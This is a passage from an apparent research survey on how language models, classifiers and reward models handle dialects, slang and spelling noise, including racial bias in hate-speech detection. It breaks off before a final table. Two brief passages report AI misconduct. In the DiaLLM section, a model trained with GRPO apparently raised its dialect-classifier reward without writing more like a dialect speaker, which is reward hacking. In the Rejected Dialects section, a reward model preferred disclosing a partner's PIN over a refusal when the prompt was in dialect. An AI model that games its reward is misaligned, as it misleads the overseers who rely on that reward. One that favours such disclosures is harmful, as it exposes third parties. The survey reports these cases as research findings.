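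They then checked whether the speakers' text was difficult simply because it was unfamiliar. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), where $w_i$ is the i-th token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Llama 3.1 70B had an average perplexity of 9.4 on the standard questions and 17.5 on the dialect ones. A perplexity of 17.5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 17.5 equally likely options. Lin and colleagues added typing errors and random word changes to the standard questions until their perplexity exceeded that of the dialect ones. At similar perplexity, the two larger of the three models still did worse on the dialect questions than on the altered standard ones, so unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the drop.

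The rules may have had less effect because they don't cover whole phrases. The words that best distinguished the speakers' questions from the originals included "up" and "in", which come from expressions such as "wrap it up". But this means the speakers changed the style of the questions as well as the grammar.

In the CoQA experiment on Indian English, by contrast, the program's questions lowered scores more than the speakers' versions did. But those speakers only corrected the program's output, while the ReDial speakers started from the standard question and could rephrase all of it. A program's text can therefore be harder or easier than a speaker's, depending partly on how freely the speaker could rephrase.

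### M-MD3: real conversations and altered ones

Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024), in *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, compared real and program-altered text in both directions. Their dataset, M-MD3, builds on *MD3* (2023), a collection of conversations recorded in India, Nigeria and the United States. In the conversations they used, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and a partner tries to guess it. The researchers kept only games that ended in a correct guess, hid the word, and asked models to supply it.

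They used Multi-VALUE to turn the American conversations into Indian English, and had GPT-4 remove the dialect from the Indian ones. The table shows accuracy when a model predicted the word freely and when it chose from a list of all the target words.

| Conversations | GPT-4, predicting (%) | GPT-4, choosing (%) | Llama 3 70B, predicting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, original | 67.8 | 78.8 | 60.5 |
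| American, rewritten as Indian by rule | 60.0 | 74.4 | 54.0 |
| Indian, original | 45.6 | 72.5 | 43.8 |
| Indian, dialect removed | 45.8 | 77.1 | 45.8 |

The rules lowered GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the word by about 8 points, and it scored 22 points lower on the real Indian conversations. Removing the dialect from the Indian conversations hardly changed the score, so most of the 22 points may have another cause. The two drops therefore don't show that the rules reproduce only about a third of the effect of dialect. The American players knew the target words better and needed 4.1 turns on average, compared with 6.8 for the Indian players. One Indian player led a partner to "Adele" by first describing idli, a breakfast food.

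When GPT-4 could choose from a list, removing the dialect closed 4.6 points of the 6.3-point gap between the Indian and American conversations. But there were at most 160 Indian test conversations, so chance could move each score by seven or eight points. GPT-4 also sometimes wrote a summary instead of a conversation, and the researchers dropped failed conversions, so the original and altered sets don't match exactly. The cause of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the human partners had guessed every one of these words.

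### Artificial and real typing errors

Training on text altered by a program can also fail to prepare a model for real variation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) showed this for spelling in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They made artificial errors by swapping or scrambling letters, or by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. They took real errors from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' writing, and inserted them wherever a word had a recorded error.

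A French-to-English model scored 42.5 BLEU on clean text and 17.4 on text with real errors. Training on the best mixture of artificial errors raised the second score only to 18.7, while training on real errors raised it to 36.0. The 36.0 is probably inflated, because the training and test errors came from the same list. In a sample of about 40 real German errors, 34% came from how words sound and 32% were missing letters, and the artificial errors imitated neither kind.

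Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got much better results by also deleting and inserting letters at random. Their mixture recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to real errors and barely affected scores on clean text. Without deletions, most of the German gain disappeared. This supports Belinkov and Bisk's diagnosis that their own artificial errors were the wrong kind.

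The improved mixture still did not help with Reddit posts. French-to-English translation rose from 23.6 to 24.1 BLEU, and English-to-French fell from 21.1 to 20.6. Karpukhin and colleagues note that these posts contain few misspellings but many new words, emoticons and short forms, such as "catho" for "catholique". Random deletions are unlikely to produce that form consistently. The same limit probably applies to dialect, since there is little reason to expect training on grammar changes generated by rules to teach a model unfamiliar words or phrases.

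### Japanese, Vietnamese and the widest test

DialectBench (2024), the widest multilingual test, covers ten tasks and 281 language varieties in 40 groups. Its sentiment data does not include English dialects, a gap that BESSTIE helps to fill. Lin and colleagues summarise DialectBench as showing that non-standard dialects cause problems for two older multilingual models in translation and in working out the grammar of sentences.

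Narrower studies can compare matched sentences. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, had people from six dialect regions rewrite 400 standard Vietnamese items, giving 2,400 rewrites. Ten models scored an average of 2.8 percentage points lower on the rewrites than on the originals. The loss reached 6.2 points for one group of central dialects, while scores for northern Vietnamese, which is closest to the written standard, rose by 0.4. The dialects with the largest losses also had the highest perplexity relative to the standard text.

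GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, averaged 77.8% on the standard items and about one point less on the dialects. A difference this small could come from the rewrites themselves, since reviewers judged that 6.5% of them lost the original meaning and another 21.4% only partly kept it.

Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, tested translation into English from 20 Japanese dialects. Speakers had put standard sentences into their own dialect, so each sentence exists in both forms. The researchers divide the dialect score by the standard score:

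$$\text{Robustness}=\frac{S_{\text{dialect}}}{S_{\text{standard}}}$$

The result depends heavily on the metric used to score the translations. Four text models kept between 73% and 86% of their BLEU score, which counts matching words, but between 90% and 96% of their BLEURT score, which estimates similarity of meaning. Dialect input may therefore often change the wording of the English translation while leaving its meaning much the same.

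Robustness was usually lower for spoken input. Real people recorded the dialect sentences, while a computer voice read the standard ones, so some of the extra loss may come from the difference between natural and synthetic speech.

### Does dialect training improve understanding or production?

A model may understand a dialect without being able to write it. *DiaLLM* tests both abilities in models trained further on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties in the International Corpus of English. The researchers then finetuned the models to follow instructions, using ordinary examples for one version and examples rewritten by Multi-VALUE for another. The table shows BESSTIE scores for the version finetuned on ordinary examples.

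| Model and task | Before (%) | After further training (%) | After finetuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, sentiment | 86.1 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sentiment | 85.2 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, sarcasm | 37.5 | 42.8 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sarcasm | 38.3 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sarcasm | 34.4 | 12.5 | 25.8 |

Only Qwen clearly improved on both tasks. Gemma was already instruction-tuned, and further training on plain text probably cost it some of its ability to follow instructions. Training on dialect text therefore doesn't reliably improve understanding, at least in models this small.

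The effect on what models wrote was clearer. Training aimed at one variety made a model's replies recognisably Australian, Indian or northern British, and human judges rated them more dialectal than replies from a model given broader training. The human ratings cover only Llama, with two judges per dialect. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a similar divide for Arabic in *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding*. Every model it tested did worse in dialect than in standard Arabic, and strong models were better at following a conversation than at replying in the right dialect.

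The last stage of *DiaLLM* used a reward to encourage dialect in the replies. For two of the three training methods, a classifier estimated the probability $p_i$ that a reply contained each of a list of grammatical and lexical features, and the researchers combined these into a score:

$$\phi_{\text{dialect}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

This score made up 80% of the reward, and the other 20% was for keeping the meaning of a reference answer. GRPO, the method that optimised the reward most aggressively, produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers, and human judges did not rate its replies as the most dialectal. The model had apparently learned to raise its classifier score without writing more like a speaker of the dialect.

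## Hate-speech classifiers and African American English

Whether a post is abusive is a matter of judgement, unlike the answer to an arithmetic question in ReDial, which is the same in any dialect. Classifiers learn that judgement from posts that people have labelled. If those people mistake ordinary African American English for rudeness, the classifier will learn their mistake. Two teams reported evidence of this in 2019, using Twitter datasets popular in hate-speech research. Both used an earlier method to guess each tweet's dialect.

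### Guessing dialect from the neighbourhood

In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) took public tweets from 2013 that carried US coordinates and matched each one to its census block group, an area where typically 600 to 3,000 people live. For each user u, they averaged the block groups' shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents over all of the user's tweets, which gave four numbers, written π_u. Removing retweets, promotional messages and accounts with 1,000 or more followers left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

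People in mostly Black neighbourhoods don't always write in African American English, so the method also considers the words. It assumes that each of the four census categories has its own word frequencies, φ, and that each tweet m mixes the categories in its own proportions, θ_m:

$$\theta_m\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha\,\pi_u),\qquad z_t\sim\theta_m,\qquad w_t\sim\phi_{z_t}$$

z_t is the category that produced the t-th word, w_t. The category proportions in a user's tweets match the user's neighbourhood on average, and α sets how far a single tweet can depart from that average. The program estimates the word frequencies and the proportions together. A tweet in standard English can therefore get a low score for African American English even if it comes from a mostly Black neighbourhood.

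The scores track the dialect. The spelling "iont", for "I don't", is about 930 times as likely under the African American word frequencies as under the others. Habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", is 12 times as common among users with high African American scores as among those with high white scores.

The method still makes errors because the census describes the author's neighbourhood rather than the author, many African Americans don't use the dialect, and some of its speakers aren't African American. People who share their location may also differ from other users. One of the four categories, "Asian", failed because it mostly collected foreign languages. Dialect grammar was most common in tweets with scores of about 0.7 to 0.8, and less common above that. Blodgett and colleagues suggest this is because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter. A very high score may therefore reflect a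 few typical words more than dialect grammar.

### Five times as many false alarms

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a neural classifier on each of two datasets. The smaller one contains about 25,000 tweets that its builders found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. Crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The larger one contains about 100,000 tweets, which workers labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

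The false-positive rate for a dialect group g is the share of its non-offensive tweets that the classifier calls offensive. With y as the annotators' label and ŷ as the classifier's answer, it is:

$$\mathrm{FPR}_g=\mathbb{P}(\hat y=\text{offensive}\mid y\neq\text{offensive},\,g)$$

On the smaller dataset, the classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in African American English, about five times the 9.0% rate for white-aligned English, the language that the 2016 method associates with white neighbourhoods. For the "abusive" label in the larger dataset, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

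The first pair of figures may overstate the risk to harmless tweets. The dataset has three separate classes, so its "non-offensive" tweets appear to include those labelled hate speech. Some of the false positives may therefore be hate speech that the classifier misclassified as offensive. This should matter less in the larger dataset, where ordinary tweets far outnumber hateful ones.

Overall accuracy did not reveal how often the classifier misjudged non-offensive tweets in African American English. On the smaller dataset, it classified 94.3% of the African American English tweets correctly, compared with 87.5% of the white-aligned ones, yet it got 46.3% of the non-offensive African American English tweets wrong. Because its error rate on all African American English tweets was only 5.7%, the non-offensive ones can make up at most 12% of the group (5.7/46.3). At least 88% were therefore labeled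 "offensive", and a classifier could score well by giving nearly every tweet in the group that label.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simpler classifiers, based on counts of words and short phrases, on five datasets. They ran these classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language the 2016 method linked to Black neighbourhoods and 14.5 million by users whose language it linked to white ones. The table shows how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets. The first two datasets are the ones Sap and colleagues used.

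| Training data | Class | Black-aligned tweets flagged (%) | White-aligned tweets flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets found with Hatebase terms | Offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 |
| | Hate speech | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| About 100,000 tweets, partly sampled at random | Abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 |
| | Hateful | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| 20,000 tweets labelled by researchers | Harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 17,000 tweets labelled by researchers | Sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 |
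| | Racism | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 7,000 tweets labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the figures are not error rates, and some of the flags may be correct. Still, Black-aligned tweets were flagged more often in every row except racism, a class the classifier hardly ever used. Choosing annotators carefully didn't prevent the gap. The classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

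### When the test set has the same bias

Unlike a corrupted photograph, which keeps its original label, these tweets have no earlier version in standard English with a reliable label. The annotators saw only the text, and many may not have known the dialect. In the smaller dataset, the "offensive" label has a correlation of 0.42 with the probability that a tweet is in African American English.

A model trained on such labels can learn to rate harmless dialect as toxic. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective, a toxicity detector made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Speakers of African American English use the second sentence without hostility.

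A model can therefore match every label in its test set and still be wrong. Suppose that 100 tweets are harmless but annotators mark 30 of them offensive. A classifier that reproduces every label has a false-positive rate of zero on the test, although it wrongly flags 30% of the tweets. Sap and colleagues' measurements have the same limitation because they count only mistakes on tweets that the annotators had not marked offensive. If the annotators were too strict with the dialect, the true rates could be higher.

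Adding more examples of the unfamiliar kind, the usual remedy for a distribution shift, might not help here. Davidson and colleagues point out that African American English is already over-represented in the smaller dataset because some of the search terms are common in the dialect. More tweets labeled the same way would only reinforce the classifier's bias.

### Telling annotators which dialect they are reading

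Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge tweets differently if they knew the likely dialect. They collected five judgments of each of 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, using Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, with different workers in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. Another saw the tweet and the dialect inferred by the 2016 method, and a third saw the tweet and the author's likely race, which the researchers guessed from the dialect. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

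| What workers saw | Could offend anyone (%) | Offensive to the worker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

Knowing a tweet's dialect or its author's race made workers clearly less likely to say that the tweet could offend someone. Only knowing the author's race had a statistically significant effect on whether workers said the tweet offended them personally.

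However, the instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless in African American English, including a reclaimed form of the n-word and the suffix "-ass", so the experiment changed more than their knowledge of the dialect. Some workers may have followed this hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the study had no reference judgments from speakers of the dialect. It shows that the labels depend on what annotators are told, but not which labels are right.

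### Noisy dialect scores, slurs and topics

Critics can object that the inferred dialect is too unreliable to support these comparisons. Random errors would mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller than it is. Errors tied to particular words are more worrying because they could inflate the gap. Davidson and colleagues warn that the 2016 method may identify Black-aligned language by some of the same words that the classifiers use to detect abuse.

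Sap and colleagues also tested tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, including 374 African American and 3,184 white users. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave the African American users' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white users. Grouping tweets by inferred dialect instead gave averages of 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap is therefore not just a product of the dialect scores, but it is only about a third as large when measured by stated race. This is probably partly because many African Americans tweet in standard English much of the time. Word-related errors in the dialect scores may also contribute, but these figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

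Reclaimed slurs account for part of the gap. The reclaimed form of the n-word appears in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and the classifier trained on the larger dataset labels more than 90% of these tweets hateful in both groups. The word therefore adds about 2.1 points (2.25 × 0.912) to the Black-aligned rate of "hateful" tweets and about 0.1 points to the white-aligned rate, which accounts for 1.9 of the 5.0 points between them. For the "offensive" class in the smaller dataset, the same word and "bitch" together account for at most about 2 of the 10.8 points.

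When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contain the reclaimed slur, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset labeled 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech. It seems right to judge the word more harshly when outsiders use it, but a classifier given only the text has to infer who is speaking. The bias doesn't depend on this word alone. When Sap and colleagues removed every tweet containing it from the larger dataset, the correlation between dialect and the "hateful" label fell from 0.141 to 0.047, but the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.355 to 0.376.

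Topic is harder to rule out, because people who write in different dialects may also tweet about different things, and some subjects attract more insults. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that certain topics in the larger dataset are disproportionately associated with African American English and also disproportionately labelled abusive. Either biased labels or real differences in abuse could produce that pattern. Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that tweets are equally toxic on average in each dialect. Checking that assumption would require a random sample of tweets and annotators who know the dialect. Alternatively, researchers can hold the topic fixed by writing the same message in both dialects, as some of the newer studies do.

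### Filtering, relabelling and retraining

The simplest repair is to filter out the training examples that cause the problem. Sap and colleagues' checks suggest that deleting all tweets containing a particular word would help little. When they left out one word at a time, almost all the correlations between dialect and the labels stayed about the same.

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Xia, Field and Tsvetkov trained a classifier with a penalty for internal features that revealed a tweet's dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English with little loss of accuracy. But the classifier still learned from the original labels, so agreement with them is weak evidence that its remaining flags are correct.

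Zhou, Sap and colleagues found in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) that filtering and special training procedures had limited success in reducing bias. They also had a language model translate tweets into white-aligned English, and removed the "toxic" label if a classifier judged the translation harmless. Classifiers trained on the corrected labels associated dialect with toxicity less strongly, and the team concluded that correcting biased labels works better than trying to debias a model trained on them. Relabeling can fail if the translation drops an insult along with the dialect.

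Blodgett and colleagues had much more success with language identification, which is often the first step in processing tweets. A widely used program, langid.py, recognised only 80.1% of tweets with high African American scores as English, compared with 96.8% of those with high white scores. The team overrode the program's answer when their own model was confident that a tweet was in one of the American varieties, which raised the shares to 99.5% and 99.9%. They could easily check that this worked because people agree that these tweets are in English, whereas there is no such agreement about which tweets are abusive.

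### Commercial services and language models as moderators

There is less evidence about deployed services. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and several studies have compared its scores with inferred dialect. Sap and colleagues found correlations between toxicity and African American English of 0.31 and 0.45 in the two abuse datasets, but only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which tests how often language models produce toxic text, reports correlations of 0.16 and 0.21 for two sets of human-written text. A toxicity detector may therefore look much more biased on datasets that researchers built by searching for offensive terms than on everyday posts.

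*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 with about five million queries. The audit found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and that they flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much content about Black people. Reclaimed slurs overlap with dialect, but the audit compared posts by the group they were about, as WILDS does with Civil Comments, rather than by the dialect they were written in. The results make dialect bias in these services plausible but do not measure it.

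The audited services differed widely. On Civil Comments, Google's moderation service wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments, while Perspective flagged only 3.3%. But Perspective also missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written text that expresses prejudice without slurs. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the thresholds partly explain these results. A website can reduce false alarms, probably including some on posts in dialect, by acting only on higher scores, but it would then miss more abuse.

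Some developers and researchers now use general-purpose language models to classify posts. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 of them between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages, each in both standard English and African American English with the same content, and had the models label whether each was toxic and whether it was angry. On average, the models labeled the dialect versions toxic 9.1 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 models showed a gap in that direction. The average gap for "angry" was 15.3 points, and all 19 models applied that label more often to the dialect versions.

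This design removes the objection about topic and doesn't require inferring dialect. However, all 20 messages express confrontation or frustration, so the result may not apply to friendly ones. Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying nine grammatical features, which can give them more dialect features than real messages have, as in VALUE. The models also judged messages in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects, and the contrast may have affected their answers. Newer models have since replaced most of the 19.

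In the same study, when only the name in a short self-introduction changed, the models rated people with typically Black names as hireable 3.1 points more often than people with typically white names. When the dialect changed to African American English instead, they rated the writer as hireable 30.5 points less often. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid discrimination by name, which is easy to audit, but have left the less visible bias against dialect largely uncorrected.

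### What reward models prefer

Bias can also enter through a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Developers use its scores to train chatbots to be helpful and harmless. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They rewrote the prompts and replies in African American English, using VALUE's grammar rules and a program that respells words to match pronunciation. All 17 models picked the better reply less often after the rewriting, by an average of 4 percentage points. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model preferred a refusal in the standard English version, but it preferred the reply "1234" when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

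All 17 models also scored the standard version of a reply higher than the rewritten one. But this preference didn't hold up on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets with a standard English translation, where nine models scored the African American English version significantly higher and six scored it lower, often by very little. Both comparisons have weaknesses. Evaluators had rated the respelling program's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been penalising awkward text. The tweets aren't chatbot replies, and the models had to score them without a prompt.

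In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten other reward models on ReDial's questions, which speakers of African American English had rewritten. This time the reply stayed the same and only the dialect of the question changed. Eight of the ten models showed a significant preference, but all the effects were small and every model's preference depended on the task. On average, the models scored replies higher after standard English questions in programming, and after African American English questions in logic and planning. One model's overall preference reversed after further training to follow instructions.

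Yang also had the models score single words and word fragments. On average, the models gave higher scores to those that appeared only in dialect text, such as "wanna" and "lil", than to those that appeared only in standard text. A developer who checked a reward model for bias one word at a time could therefore conclude that the model favours the dialect, even if it gives lower scores to whole programming questions written in that dialect.

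## Slang tests: from Urban Dictionary to content moderation

Slang is harder to test than dialect grammar, which changes slowly enough for linguists to catalogue it and for the rules behind VALUE and Multi-VALUE to stay usable for years. Slang meanings are often local. *From Utterances to Networks* (Wang, Underwood and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit forum for the novels *A Song of Ice and Fire*, where "book!Sansa" means the character Sansa as written in the books. Many slang terms also reuse ordinary words. *NEO-BENCH* (2024), a test built from new words of 2020 to 2023, includes "ice" for petrol and diesel cars that take up charging spaces.

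A program that searches for slang words also finds many sentences that use those words with other meanings. For *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) searched examples from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, for terms from queer communities, such as "tea" and "bear". They discarded 58% of the 3,184 sentences they found because the word had an unrelated meaning.

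A slang test may become outdated soon after publication, because slang terms can change meaning or fall out of use. Developers may also have scraped its examples from the web for training data before anyone runs the test, just as web image collections include noisy and blurred pictures.

### How 3,480 candidates became 377 phrases

In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested language models on Australian and Indian slang. They took 2,540 Australian and 940 Indian candidate phrases from Wiktionary and looked up definitions and example sentences in Urban Dictionary. One native speaker of each variety then removed irrelevant or wrong entries, which left 313 Australian phrases (12%) and 64 Indian ones (7%). Because only one speaker judged each variety, we can't tell how often a second would have agreed. The final list still includes "absolute unit" (a very large person), a phrase people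 use well beyond Australia and India.

Dilsiz and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write four short scenarios for each phrase, which gave 1,492 new texts. Each has named characters, a setting and one quotation containing the phrase. In one, a man from Melbourne asks a colleague at a London advertising agency, "you keen for a quick smoko?" The definition in the prompt describes "smoko" as building-site slang for a tea or smoking break, so an advertising agency is a slightly odd setting. They measured how much the scenarios differed from one another but don't report having speakers check them.

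In every task, the model receives a text with the slang phrase blanked out. It either fills the blank without help, fills it after a hint that the answer is Australian or Indian slang, or chooses from four phrases, where the three wrong options are random phrases from the same variety. The table gives average accuracy and the highest score any model reached on either variety.

| Task | Web examples (%) | Generated scenarios (%) | Highest score (%) |
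|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the phrase | 4 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Supply it, with the hint | 7 | 2 | 13.0 |
| Choose among four | 50 | 49 | 80.0 |

Across both kinds of text, the models averaged 2% when they supplied the phrase without a hint and 49% when they chose it from a list.

### What the 2% and the 49% measure

The 2% is low partly because only an exact match counts. One of the paper's examples is "we have decided to prepone the meeting to 10 AM", where "prepone" is Indian English for moving something to an earlier time. A model that filled in "move" instead would score zero, even though the word fits the sentence.

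Native speakers sorted 120 of the worst answers from OLMo 2, the largest model in the study. Of these, 35 were plainer or less regional expressions with a similar meaning or tone, such as "pie" for "maggot bag" (a meat pie). Another 38 were incoherent or unrelated, such as "34" for "amber fluid" (beer), and the rest fell in between. These were the answers least similar to the missing phrases, so near-synonyms may be more common among the model's other mistakes.

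The hint should have discouraged plain synonyms, but it raised the average only to 4%, which suggests the models were also bad at producing regional slang. But some blanks have several good slang answers. For example, an Australian might well write "barbie" or "sausage sizzle" in "theres gonna be a ____ for the homeless", which is about an event at the beach. The paper gives no human score, so it is unclear how often a native speaker would guess the exact phrase.

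The multiple-choice task has the opposite problem. For "i just got bitten by a ____", the options are "mossie", "gonski", "ripping" and "munted", and grammar alone makes the last two unlikely. A model that always ruled out two options and guessed between the other two would score 50%, about the average here. But the best model, Qwen3-4B, clearly recognised many phrases, scoring about 80% on Indian slang and 60% on Australian.

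Dilsiz and colleagues conclude that slang is a blind spot "even for state-of-the-art systems", although they tested none. Their seven models range from BERT, released in 2018 with 110 million parameters, to OLMo 2 with seven billion, and all ran on a single Apple M1 Pro computer. The three oldest models fill one masked position, so they presumably couldn't produce a phrase of several words.

Supplying a phrase is also a different skill from classifying a text that contains it. A sentiment classifier can label "this maggot bag is cold and soggy" as a complaint from the other words alone, without ever having to produce "maggot bag".

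### Examples the models may have memorised

The models did better on the web examples than on the generated scenarios, and Dilsiz and colleagues suspect contamination, meaning the test material was already in the training data. A model that had memorised an Urban Dictionary sentence could recall the missing phrase. But the two kinds of text also differ in style and length, which could explain the gap just as well. The Indian scenarios average 468 characters and the Indian web examples 114.

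Denitto and Savoldi checked for memorisation directly by asking models to pick out the original Urban Dictionary sentence from versions with a few words changed. A model that reliably picks the original has probably seen it before. From the results, they estimated contamination at 57% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11% to 17% for two Llama models, and zero for Qwen3-32B.

In the main test, models had to define a slang term. Remembering an example sentence helps less here than in a fill-in-the-blank test, because the sentence doesn't contain the definition. Claude's definitions scored about the same as the other models' on automatic measures of similarity to a reference definition.

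However, these measures are too coarse to settle the question. The researchers also checked 50 definitions by hand for each of two models under two conditions. When Claude was given only the term, 70% of its definitions were correct. When it was also given an example sentence and a note that the term was queer slang, all 50 were correct. Llama 4 Scout improved from 64% to 90%. The automatic score for similarity of meaning barely reflected these improvements, rising by about 0.01 for both models, from 0.85 to 0.86.

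### Words newer than the training data

Researchers can avoid contamination by testing a model on words that appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Such a test becomes outdated as developers train new models on later text. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) therefore dates each of 4,271 new Korean words by its earliest known use and reports separate scores for words from before and after each model's cutoff, so the same list remains useful when newer models come out.

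The table shows three of the 21 models, with the score for older words first and the score for words after the cutoff second.

| Task | GPT-5.6 sol (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word | 57.5 / 19.5 | 40.8 / 11.2 | 64.9 / 25.8 |
| Define it, given one sentence that uses it | 70.0 / 41.5 | 62.2 / 41.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 |
| Choose the word that fits a sentence, from four | 97.8 / 100.0 | 92.8 / 86.4 | 98.3 / 94.6 |

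These models are much stronger than the ones in *Far Out*, but they show the same gap between producing an answer and choosing one. They picked the right word 85.9% of the time even when they couldn't define it. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows a word, although it shows that the model can use context.

Models struggle with recent words even when those words appeared before the cutoff. In an analysis of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, probably because people had not yet written much about them. Letting models search the web narrowed the gap for new words but did not close it.

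The split by date is imperfect because people may have used a word before its earliest recorded appearance. A check of 100 entries found earlier uses for 16, and the team then searched more deeply. Models can also work out some new words from their parts. About two thirds of the institutional terms in the collection are strings of familiar nouns, whereas half of the colloquial words are blends or abbreviations, whose parts are harder to recognize. Given only the word, commercial models correctly defined 37% of the institutional terms and 27% of the colloquial ones. A language model graded the definitions, and a human rater agreed with its grades 81% of the time. GPT-5.6 sol's perfect score on the newest words is probably based on only a few items, since its cutoff is February 2026.

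### Detecting slang and guessing its origin

Sun and colleagues came closer to testing classification. They took subtitles from 100 films, half American and half British, and had three crowd workers mark the slang in each sampled sentence. The workers found slang in 7,488 sentences, but at least two of them agreed on the exact term in only 2,256, so people evidently disagree a lot about what counts as slang. The team also kept 17,512 sentences in which all three workers found no slang, for comparison. An earlier test had mixed slang from dictionaries with ordinary sentences from newspapers, so a model could do well just by telling the two sources apart.

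Without finetuning, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 84.4 for deciding whether a sentence contained slang and 64.1 for picking out the slang words. RoBERTa, a far smaller model trained on this dataset, scored 84.2 and 71.4. Finetuned GPT-3.5 scored highest, with 90.1 and 77.8. GPT-4 may have done poorly at picking out words partly because the GPT models often failed to follow the required output format without finetuning.

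A model that detects slang well may not understand it. Most of the models detected British slang more often than American slang, yet those whose word probabilities the researchers could examine assigned lower probabilities to the British terms. Sun and colleagues suggest that models treat rare usage as a sign of slang. GPT-3, for example, failed to flag "pissed" in a sentence where it gave that word a higher probability than "angry". If this explanation is right, a model may become worse at detecting a term as the term becomes more familiar.

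The team also asked models to identify the region and period a sentence came from. To find out whether the models relied on slang, the researchers hid either the slang word or another content word. Hiding the slang word lowered GPT-3's accuracy much more, and the effect was weaker in newer GPT models. BERT-like models sometimes did better without the slang word, so they were probably using other clues. Slang can therefore help a language model infer a writer's background, which Sun and colleagues regard as a privacy risk.

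A platform may be able to give a model a glossary instead of relying on it to know the slang already. Wang and colleagues used glossaries that Reddit moderators had compiled for their own forums, and labelled slang in 1,333 comments from 23 of those forums. A small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, had an F1 score of 93.4 when it was given one term with its definition and asked whether a comment used that meaning. When it was given the forum's whole glossary, the score fell to 84.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the longer input and to trouble following the output instructions. Updating a glossary is much easier than retraining a model, but someone has to notice the new terms first.

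### Do moderators understand teenagers?

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language*, collected 100 expressions popular with children and young teenagers. They tested 18 parents, 12 professional moderators, 24 people aged 11 to 14, and four language models that are now several generations old. The table shows how well each group explained what the expressions meant, recognised how the meaning varied with context, and identified possible harm.

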